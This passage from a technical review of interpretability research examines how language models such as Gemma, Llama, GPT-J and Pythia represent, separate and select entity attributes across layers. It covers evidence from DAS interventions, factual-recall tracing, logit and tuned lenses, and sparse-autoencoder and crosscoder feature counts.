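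| Model | Attribute | DAS | Sparse autoencoder features | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Continent | 85% | 72% | 62% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Country | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Language | 70% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Continent | 83% | 72% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country | 64% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Language | 70% | 57% | 57% |

The random scores serve as the baseline because two cities often share a value. If both are in Europe, a swap that does nothing still produces the expected continent. DAS beat the random scores by 21 to 23 points for continent but only 13 to 16 for country and language. Country is therefore partly separable in newer models, but far from cleanly.

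In Gemma-2 2B, DAS isolated the country well at layers 18 and 19 of 26, about 0.7 of the depth, when the source prompt asked about a different attribute from the base prompt. This result may come from the last token, since Mueller and colleagues contrast it with the failure of whole-state swaps at that token in later layers. If so, the last token's hidden state still contained the country even though the source prompt had not asked for it. When the source was an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia, scores were generally lower, and the signal appeared at the city's token in the middle layers.

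### A closer look at language

An average score also may not show that a subspace works only for some values. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used multi-task DAS to isolate the language attribute in Llama-3.1 8B. Layer 14 of 32 gave the best results, again close to half depth, but only 14.3% of swaps between cities held out from training produced the right answer.

To find out where the subspace worked, they tried swapping every pair of cities in a sample in both directions and linked two cities if both swaps succeeded. Only about 10% of pairs were linked. English-speaking cities formed one group and Spanish-speaking cities another. Swaps succeeded about 98% of the time within each group but mostly failed between other cities.

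Li and colleagues conclude that the method achieved isolation by collapsing the attribute it was meant to isolate. Even the 98% is weak evidence of success. If people speak English in both cities, the correct answer does not change after the swap, so a subspace that transferred nothing would pass. Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern in RAVEL, where the multi-task subspace for language had an Iso of 90.3% and a Cause of 20.0% on new prompts.

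The figure for Llama-3.1 is well below the 70% in MIB, possibly because half of MIB's test cases count an unchanged answer as correct and because the two studies used different test pairs. Together, the results suggest that language is only weakly separable in the middle layers, at least with linear subspaces.

### Features found without labels

DAS learns from examples of the answers researchers want, so it may find a separation that the model doesn't normally use. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they learn their features without labels. If the model naturally kept country and language in separate features, copying a few of those features from one input to another should change one attribute without changing the other.

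In the test described in *SAEBench* (2025), the autoencoder converts the hidden states at "Paris" and "Tokyo" into features. A learned on–off mask selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the result goes back into the model. Only the mask has to be trained on labelled examples.

Autoencoder features have separated attributes poorly so far. In MIB, even at their best layer, they scored at most 10 points above a random subspace, and for language in Llama-3.1 8B they did no better than a random subspace. Selecting individual neurons worked at least as well in most cases. Autoencoder features may follow particular cities or groups of cities more closely than attributes, so their failure does not prove that the model entangles the attributes. It does mean that the separation found by DAS does not emerge readily without supervision.

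*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies a concept that the prompt never names. Each prompt gave Gemma-2 27B pairs such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra." followed by another city, and the model had to give the capital of that city's country. The experiment copied the output of two attention heads (components of an attention block) at the last token in layer 24 of 46. The copied output came from prompts that had a different form and asked for telephone calling codes, given universities.

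If the source prompt was about a Canadian university, the model should now answer the base prompt with "Ottawa", the capital of Canada, even though the answer to the source prompt was a calling code. The expected answer ranked first in more than 40% of cases and in the top ten in at least 73%. Before the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

At about half depth, then, these heads passed the country to the last token in a form that did not depend on the question. This separates the country from the type of answer, but not the country's attributes from one another, because the model used the same information for both capitals and calling codes. A probe might find that capital and calling code overlap at this stage simply because the model has not yet derived either from the country.

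### Subspaces that the model does not use

A successful swap doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the subspace. Muratore and Mathis note that several subspaces may produce the same behaviour, and that a swap can change the output through an unrelated pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed.

Suppose a model represents each city with two coordinates. The first is 1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every city, but the model would answer "Asia" if it were negative. Paris is then (1, 0) and Tokyo is (−1, 0). Replacing Paris's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with Tokyo's changes Paris to (0, −1), and the answer becomes "Asia". This happens because the diagonal direction mixes the two coordinates, so the difference between the cities in the first coordinate also changes the second. Copying the whole Tokyo state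 would reveal the problem, because the second coordinate would stay at 0 and the answer would remain "Europe".

More flexible methods have more ways to produce such results. Sun and colleagues had to hide the base prompt's question from HyperDAS because it could otherwise have learned to intervene only when the question was about the target attribute. That would earn high scores on both Cause and Iso without separating the attributes. They also trained three versions of HyperDAS for occupations, each with a different penalty on how it paired tokens. All three scored about 94% when they could blend hidden states from several tokens, but the versions with no penalty and with too strong a penalty failed when each token could be paired with only one other.

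These tests can also underestimate separation. HyperDAS found more separation than multi-task DAS in the same model, so a low score may reflect a weak method. Sun and colleagues also point out that HyperDAS can succeed only if linear features carry the attribute. If the model stores the attribute non-linearly, it could be separable in ways that these swaps cannot detect.

### Attributes that follow from one another

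Some attributes depend on each other. A city in Japan is in Asia, so a swap that changes the country to Japan but leaves the continent as Europe creates a contradiction, which RAVEL counts as a success. If the model infers the continent from the country after the swap, it will answer "Asia" and lower the Iso score, no matter how the two attributes are arranged in the layer. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for this reason.

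The relation runs in one direction, since a city in Asia need not be in Japan. The results for new cities are consistent with this. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent had an Iso of 67.3%, compared with 30.1% for swapping the country. Multi-task training raised the country's Iso to 82.7%, with a Cause of 65.6%. So the model could often give a new country while keeping its old answers about the city's other attributes. It must have stored some of those answers separately by layer 16 instead of recomputing them from the country.

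An element's atomic number determines its group and period, but neither group nor period determines the other. This makes group and period a fairer pair for testing whether one attribute can be changed without the other. Lei and Cooper's spiral intervention did not change them separately, so whether an intervention can change an element's group in Llama without changing its period remains untested.

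## Factual recall: storing many attributes and selecting one

The hidden state at "Mg" might hold many of magnesium's attributes at once, and the model might copy only the requested one to the last token while the rest fade. The model could then answer every question about magnesium correctly without ever separating the attributes. This explanation is the main alternative to Lei and Cooper's original hypothesis. Much of the evidence for it comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and similar models, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have revised parts of it.

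### From "Mg" to "12"

Take the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is". The standard account of factual recall has three stages:

1. *Enrichment.* In the early and middle layers, feed-forward blocks add facts about magnesium to the hidden state at "Mg", including facts that the prompt doesn't ask for.
2. *Transfer of the relation.* Attention carries the relation, which is the kind of fact requested ("atomic number of"), to the last token, "is".
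3. *Extraction.* In later layers, attention heads at "is" read the state at "Mg" and add the atomic number to the state at "is", where the unembedding turns it into "12".

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced these stages in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

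Blocking the last token's attention to other tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time, showed when information reaches it. Blocking attention to the entity's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the entity, regardless of their order in the prompt.

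They then applied the unembedding to the state at the last token of the entity's name and looked at the 50 highest-scoring words. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". On average, the share of the 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J when they used the average of the name's input embeddings instead. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks early in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

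Unrequested attributes, then, show no sign of fading with depth at the entity's own token. The measure is crude because it counts related words rather than facts. It may rise partly because the unembedding works better on later layers, though Geva and colleagues doubt this explains the whole increase.

The model selects an attribute as information moves to the last token. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block added to the last token a vector whose top-scoring word was the model's answer. Feed-forward blocks did this in 31.3% of prompts. In the state at the entity's token, this answer had an average rank of about 1,000, so the attention blocks had promoted it over many other candidates.

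An attention head can make this selection even if the attributes overlap. As Ferrando and colleagues describe, a head multiplies the state it reads by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current token's state. It can therefore work like an exact linear probe, reading one attribute without picking up another, even when their directions are not orthogonal. The state at "is" could receive the atomic number without the group, even though the two still overlap at "Mg".

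### Revisions to the three stages

Newer models follow this outline less closely. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the enrichment stage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the state at the entity's token after a chosen layer, so that all later layers received the same vector at that position. If the model still completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", it needs no further processing at "Merkel" after that layer. For most facts, they could freeze the state in the early to middle layers and still get the correct answer.

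They also replaced the state in individual layers with one from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, to see which layers the model could answer without. A typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts also had at least one backup route through deeper layers. This makes it hard to assign a fact to a single layer. It also means that if attributes separate at the entity's token in the late layers, the model usually doesn't need that separation to answer.

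Models also differ in which blocks matter most for recall. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward blocks matter most in GPT-style models, but attention blocks matter more in Qwen models. The evidence for the transfer stage is more consistent. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which researchers isolated the relation at the last token and inserted it into other prompts.

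The last token of a name may hold less information than the standard account assumes. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a vector that prompts a model to write out an entity's full name from a single hidden state. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly from the last token's state alone, and 93% when it could also attend to the original text. States from the middle layers worked best. Probing only the last token of a name may therefore miss information that the model stores at other tokens.

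### Linear maps from entity to answer

If heads extract attributes by multiplying with a matrix, a single linear formula might approximate the whole path from entity to answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For each relation, they approximated the final state **o** at the last token from the middle-layer state **s** at the entity's token:

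**o** ≈ βW**s** + **b**

The matrix W describes how the final state responds to small changes in **s**, averaged over eight examples. The constant **b** comes from the same examples, and β corrects for W underestimating the size of the changes. The formula was then applied to new entities to check whether it gave the same top word as the full model.

The linear map agreed with GPT-J more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. For the chief executives of companies, it agreed less than 6% of the time, although GPT-J itself named 69 of them correctly. A linear map can therefore easily extract only some of the attributes that the model recalls.

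For the relation "plays the sport of", the map worked when **s** came from layers 7 to 17 of 28, but its accuracy fell sharply in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch", in which the state at the athlete's name no longer holds the attributes and is instead used to predict the next word, "plays". When they removed the relation from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the name, the map kept improving in later layers.

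The collapse may mark the point where the model stops retrieving the attribute from the name, rather than the point where the attribute fades. By the late layers, the last token has already received the sport, so changing the state at the name hardly affects the output. W then shrinks towards zero, and the formula returns nearly the same word for every athlete, whether or not the state still contains the sport. When the prompt omits the relation, the name is the last token, so its state always affects the output. This explanation would fit better with Geva and colleagues' finding that related words become more prominent at the entity's token throughout GPT-J.

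In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why the linear maps work for some relations and fail for others. They measured how prominent the model's answer already was when the prompt contained only the entity and the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this prominence had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the maps' accuracy. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Linear extraction seems to work best for attributes that the entity makes prominent before the prompt names a relation.

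They also took the maps apart. Each map consists of a constant part, which depends only on the relation, and a part that depends on the entity. They combined the parts for capitals and largest cities, using 22 countries where these are different cities:

| Constant part from | Entity part from | Correct answers for the relation in the constant part |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital | 12 of 22 |
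| Capital | Largest city | 12 of 22 |
| Largest city | Largest city | 12 of 22 |
| Largest city | Capital | 8 of 22 |
| Either | None | 0 of 22 |

The entity part taken from the map for largest cities worked just as well for naming capitals, so it must carry information about both cities, and the constant determines which one ranks highest. The numbers are small, and even the intact maps missed ten countries that the model answered correctly. Still, the two related attributes share a representation here, and the model could select one by adding a vector, without first separating them.

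### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models do much of their selection by addition. The final state is a sum, so each head and feed-forward block makes its own contribution to the score of every word. They measured these contributions in Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations, and distinguished four sources:

- Subject heads attend to the entity and raise the scores of its attributes.
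- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as the names of countries, almost regardless of the entity.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- Feed-forward blocks at the last token also raise the scores of many possible answers.

A simplified example shows why this works for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Suppose the Eiffel Tower adds 4 points to each of its attributes, and the relation adds 4 points to every country.

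| Word | Points from the entity | Points from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Paris | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Belgium | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If these were the only three words, the softmax would give "France" a probability of 96%. Neither source alone would have been enough to single out "France." In Pythia's actual output, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

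This selection is incomplete. Some subject heads extract the same attribute whatever the prompt asks, so "basketball" still gets a boost after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". How much of this reaches the output varies. For the prompt about England's capital, the highest-ranked of the other facts tested about England came 220th, which is still near the top of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Such leftovers may persist through training because the softmax gives them little probability, so they add little to the loss.

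Chughtai and colleagues also found that the same heads often extract closely related attributes together, such as "France" and "Paris". One head extracted countries, currencies and cities. They take this as a hint that the model stores such attributes in superposition. If so, some of the overlap reaches the output.

### When the answers are all numbers

Addition alone should not be enough to recall magnesium's atomic number. The word "12" would gain points both as an attribute of magnesium and as a possible atomic number. But so would "2", which is magnesium's group and helium's atomic number, and "3", which is magnesium's period and lithium's atomic number. To choose "12", the model needs the relation to influence which attribute it extracts, as in the standard account.

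In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in small transformers where every relation draws on the same set of answers. They proved that a one-layer network can solve it if each entity's vector has a separate block of coordinates for each relation. The feed-forward sublayer then selects the block for the requested relation. For example, if all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the relation can subtract 1 from every block except its own. A ReLU then sets the other blocks to zero and leaves the requested one unchanged.

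This requires a width proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of entities. Trained networks needed about the width that the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward block selects attributes by freezing it and giving the entities new vectors that encoded new facts. The frozen block still answered correctly, so it could not have been a store of memorised facts.

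In the proof, an entity's attributes occupy orthogonal blocks from the start, so selecting one does not depend on any earlier overlap. An attention head can also select from attributes that do overlap. Evidence of selection near the output therefore does not show how the middle layers arrange the attributes.

Larger models also combine several routes to an answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that depend on a year given in the prompt, such as who led a country at the time. In four open-weight models, the year influenced the answer both through the entity's token, whose state had already adjusted to the year, and directly through the last token. The two effects added up, and both occurred in most prompts. Selection can therefore begin at the entity's token if the deciding information comes before it. This might also happen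 in "The atomic number of Mg is", where the relation comes before "Mg".

Models can select facts stated in the prompt in a similar way. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B short texts about where several people were born and now live. The state at each place name contained a kind of address, with one direction for the person's position in the text and another for the relation's position. When they changed the relation's part of the address in the question, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer for the other relation rose. The addresses were clearest in layers 10 to 20 of 32 and weaker later, which would make sense if the model no longer uses them once it has found the answer.

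### Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens and the tuned lens show when an answer becomes visible in terms of the output vocabulary. For the state **h**ₗ after layer l and the unembedding matrix U, the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, gives:

scores = U norm(**h**ₗ)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its real unembedding. This works poorly in early layers, where the model may encode information along different directions. The tuned lens, introduced by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, therefore adds a learned translation for each layer:

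scores = U norm(Aₗ**h**ₗ + **c**ₗ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the constant **c**ₗ to bring the scores as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Lei and Cooper found that the correct number ranked high only in the later layers, whether they used the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens's translation should have corrected for a simple change of directions between layers, so the late appearance probably has another cause, such as the model selecting an answer at the last token.

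Neither lens can show that an attribute is absent. Both decode the state into next-word predictions, and an attribute can lie along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The tuned lens's training also favors discarding unrequested attributes, because the target prediction leaves them out. When the prompt is about magnesium's atomic number, a perfect tuned lens would show "12" but not magnesium's group in the periodic table, however clearly the state contained it.

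Hernandez and colleagues demonstrated this gap with an attribute lens, which applies the linear map for a chosen relation before the unembedding. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence again. GPT-J ranked the correct answer first only 2% of the time, while the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the entity, ranked it first 54% of the time. When the prompt instead told the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. They built each map from only eight examples, so it could not have stored the answers itself.

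Answers that take several tokens are also hard to read with a lens. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, the first token of the answer was "University" for 54 of them, so a lens that showed this token would reveal almost nothing about which university the state contains.

### Telling selection from separation

Suppose a prompt asks for magnesium's atomic number. If the model selects that attribute, magnesium's group in the periodic table should become harder to read from the last token's activations in the late layers. If the model instead separates the two attributes, the group should stay readable, and its direction should become closer to perpendicular to the atomic number's direction.

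Researchers would have to make the same measurements at the entity's token in prompts such as "Magnesium's atomic number is", where the model cannot yet select an attribute because the prompt names it only later. If attributes generally separate with depth, they should also separate at this token. If the separation appears only at the last token, selection is the more likely explanation.

The architecture gives a reason to expect selection. Later tokens can use a hidden state only through attention, and each attention block reads the previous layer's output. Only the unembedding reads the state after the last layer, and it uses that state to predict a single token. Keeping the group in that state would not help the model predict later tokens, even if the group were neatly separated from the atomic number. If a later prediction requires the group, attention can retrieve it from the earlier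 layers at "Magnesium".

The closest test is Lei and Cooper's comparison of matching and non-matching prompts, which suggests that selection occurs but is incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues' rankings also show that unrequested attributes can still influence the scores for the next word. Neither study tested whether the unrequested attributes that remain at the last token affect the text that follows.

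Attention blocking could test whether the model uses the trace of the group at the first "is". Researchers could extend the prompt to "Magnesium's atomic number is 12 and its group is" and prevent the final "is" from attending to the first "is" in the late layers, then block its attention to "Magnesium" instead in a separate run. They would also have to block the tokens in between, which might pass the information on. If the model still gave the correct group in the first run but failed in the second, the trace at the first "is" would be unused, even if a probe could read the group from it perfectly.

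## Counting features layer by layer

Lei and Cooper's preprint described a transition from superposition to separation. If superposition is taken strictly to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the middle layers should be the most crowded, and the crowding should ease towards the output. Testing this requires counting the features at each layer. Two of the three main studies found the most crowding in the early layers, while the third, on very small models, found it in the middle.

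### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers estimate them from its hidden states. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. An encoder turns the hidden state **h** into a long list of activations, most of them zero:

**z** = ReLU(W**h** + **b**)

A decoder multiplies each activation by a learned direction and adds up the results:

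**ĥ** = z₁**d₁** + z₂**d₂** + … + z_D**d_D**

The dictionary size D is usually many times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce

|**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activation, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with only a few directions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Researchers often call the dictionary's entries latents rather than features, because an entry may not match anything the language model uses.

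The number of latents in a dictionary is a poor measure of how many features a layer holds. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on hidden states from halfway through Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token. Many latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up about 2% of the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% of the one with 4 million and 65% of the one with 34 million. The three dictionaries therefore had about 1, 2.7 and 12 million working latents for the same layer.

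### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives less weight to latents the model rarely uses. They run many texts through the model and calculate each latent's share of the total activation:

pᵢ = activation of latent i, summed over all samples / activation of all latents, summed over all samples

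They then calculate the entropy of these shares, which is highest when all latents have equal shares, and convert it into an effective number of features:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_D ln p_D)

F = exp(H)

Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives their measure of superposition. If a layer with two neurons has four latents, the result depends on how evenly the model uses them:

| Shares of the four latents | F | F/N for two neurons |
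|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Bereska and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition. The last row is a reason to treat this interpretation as approximate, because four directions in two dimensions must overlap even if the model rarely uses three of them. The formula measures how widely activation is spread over the dictionary and contains no angles, so the directions **d** affect it only through the training of the autoencoder.

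Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each with 20 features and 5 neurons. They trained the networks at different levels of sparsity and fitted a dictionary with 40 latents to each one. The superposition estimated from the dictionaries had a correlation of 0.94 with the values calculated directly from the networks' weights.

Bereska and colleagues also tested whether the count keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger, using networks with 64 hidden neurons and dictionaries with between 32 and 1,024 latents. The count levelled off when the penalty λ was at least 0.1, but kept growing when λ was 0.01 because the autoencoder kept dividing the same features into finer pieces. A λ of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Since nobody knows the right setting for a language model, they recommend comparing counts made under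 identical conditions rather than treating any count as the literal number of features.

### The course across Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, using dictionaries that other researchers had trained. The number of effective features was highest in feed-forward blocks, lower in hidden states, and lowest in attention blocks. The count grew in the early layers and peaked in one of the first feed-forward blocks at about 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. It shrank through the middle layers, grew again, and fell at the end.

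The paper also gives a lower peak figure of 5,600 effective features from 21,000 active latents, which would be about 11 times the number of neurons. Both figures imply heavy superposition.

Only the final drop in this curve matches the hypothesis. The count shrinks in the middle layers, where the hypothesis predicts the most superposition, and rises in the late layers before it falls again. The peak is also in the output of a feed-forward block, while Lei and Cooper studied the hidden state, to which all blocks contribute. Bereska and colleagues point out that the curve resembles earlier measurements of intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's hidden states.

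They call the analysis preliminary and leave models with billions of parameters to future work. Pythia-70M is tiny, and each of its six layers covers as much relative depth as 13 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. The final fall could therefore correspond to a gradual change over many layers of a larger model, or to a change only at the very end.

### Two studies from 2023

The early peak agrees with older evidence from individual neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons of a feed-forward block. If a probe with one neuron reliably detects French text, that neuron may be dedicated to French, but if it takes several neurons that each also respond to other things, the feature may be in superposition.

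In the early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated phrases. Three neurons that detected "social security" each responded to other phrases too, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Neurons that share features should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which suppress weak interference. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

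The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond only to a particular context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Switching off the French neuron raised loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues caution that proving a neuron has only one function is extremely difficult. Even if these neurons each have only one function, other features in the same layers may still be in superposition.

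The other study fits the hypothesis better. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated how many features are active at once rather than how many the model uses across all texts. They decomposed each hidden state into a sum of learned directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and calculated

(reconstruction error + λ × sum of the activations) / (λ × largest activation)

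The result is 5 when reconstruction is perfect and five features are equally active. In four small BERT models, this number was lowest at the embeddings, rose with depth, and fell again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the last layers keep only the features that matter for the prediction. Such selection would also reduce interference, because fewer features would be present together. However, BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so its last layers have a somewhat different task from Llama's.

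The number of features a layer uses across all texts can change independently of the number it uses at any one token. One layer might use 10,000 features in total but only 50 per token, and a later layer might use the same 10,000 but only 20 per token, which would make its hidden states less crowded.

### When a trend comes from the measure

A decline in superposition with depth can also be an artefact. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding of this kind. The original analysis used fixed cut-offs to sort features into categories, and the later layers seemed to have more features with a single meaning. The trend disappeared with continuous measures. One of these, the effective rank, was between 1.9 and 2.0 at all six layers. The model was a small network trained on financial data, so the result is not direct evidence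 about language models, but the same problem could affect any study that relies on cut-offs.

Word identity is another possible confound. The metal lead and the verb "lead" can share a token, so their hidden states start out the same and diverge only as the model takes in the context. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared words can therefore look like superposition. In GPT-2, its measure of this lexical effect fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last. In Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B, it started above 0.9 and also declined. A superposition score that falls with depth may partly reflect this decline. But in ELECTRA, which reads text in both directions, the measure fell to 0.25 at layer 6 and rose back to 0.54 by layer 11.

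### Following features from layer to layer

Researchers can also track individual features across layers instead of comparing totals. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each layer. They treated a latent as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent in the next layer. For example, a latent for panic and anxiety persisted through six layers.

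More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, and the share reached 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents in the part of the next hidden state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suggest that early layers build up features for later use and that the model then drops them.

Some latents also became more specific. One at layer 2 responded to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responded to it only in court cases. This resembles separation, but it happened in the first half of the network and involved different contexts of one word rather than several attributes of one thing.

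The kinds of features also change across layers. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens. In early layers, these latents mostly tracked structure, such as a token's position. In middle layers they tracked meaning, and in the last layers they carried signals for the output. This shift, like the turnover in GPT-2, is compatible with selection near the output.

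Turnover may be lower in other models, or under a different criterion. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 by comparing the dictionaries' weights. From the tenth layer onwards, the matched latents could replace a skipped layer with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the representation persists from one layer to the next.

Matching latents by their weights can miss causal links between them. A common method, used in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), links latents whose directions are similar. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many causal links this method misses in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent in the hidden state and a latent in the next feed-forward block's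 output together predicted a latent after that block. They then removed the feed-forward latent and checked whether the predicted one changed by at least two standard deviations.

This happened in 38,125 cases. In 88% of them, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting one. In a less complete test on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 54%. A feature that seems to vanish between layers may therefore have helped to produce a new one that points in a different direction.

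Directions can also turn gradually. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks 17 concepts in 29 models over the layers in which each concept takes shape. In 15.4% of the 493 concept-model combinations, the final direction was almost orthogonal to the initial one, with a cosine below 0.1. This share depends on how the method divides the network into regions, because a direction can turn further in a longer region. The hypothesis depends more on whether two directions turn together, because if those for atomic number and group rotate by the same amount in the same plane, the angle between them stays constant.

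### One dictionary for several layers

Dictionaries trained separately on each layer relearn any feature that persists across layers, and researchers then have to work out which latents represent the same feature. One remedy is to train a single autoencoder on hidden states from all layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that its latents were often active at several layers when results were combined over many tokens, and more so in larger models.

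A crosscoder goes further by reading all the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. For L layers, the encoder computes one shared list of activations,

**z** = ReLU(W₁**h₁** + W₂**h₂** + … + W_L**h_L** + **b**)

and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's hidden state. Each latent thus has one activation but L directions. The length of a direction indicates how much the latent contributes at that layer, and the angles between its directions show how far it rotates. Because this version reads every layer, it can use information from late layers to describe early ones. In the causal version that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, as it does in the model.

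According to Shi and colleagues, many latents in the Anthropic study contributed to most layers, while their directions changed from layer to layer. This could mean that several layers build a feature jointly, so that no single layer contains all of it, or that one layer creates the feature and later layers amplify it.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that the lengths exaggerate how widely latents spread. They trained crosscoders on eight layers and scored each latent as

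sum of its values over the layers / its largest value at any layer

The score is 8 if all layers contribute equally and 1 if only one does. In Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 when calculated from the lengths. It was only about 2 when calculated from how much each latent's activation changed as each layer's hidden state was set to zero in turn. A typical latent seemed to span almost all the layers but depended mainly on one or two.

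Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the second score by linking the weights of different layers and hiding random layers during training. With these changes, a latent for US states and cities in Gemma2-2B scored 6.9, and one for digits scored 1.0. All eight layers came from the middle of each model, so these results do not cover the last layers, where attributes should separate if the hypothesis is right.

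### Splitting, merging and missing features

Comparisons between layers assume that the dictionaries are equally good at every layer, which is hard to ensure. As with the penalty on probe weights, a fixed λ becomes relatively weaker if hidden states grow longer with depth. Templeton and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by rescaling the hidden states before training.

A dictionary can also split one feature into many latents. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two clusters, where a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Choosing between them by training loss would therefore give the wrong number of latents.

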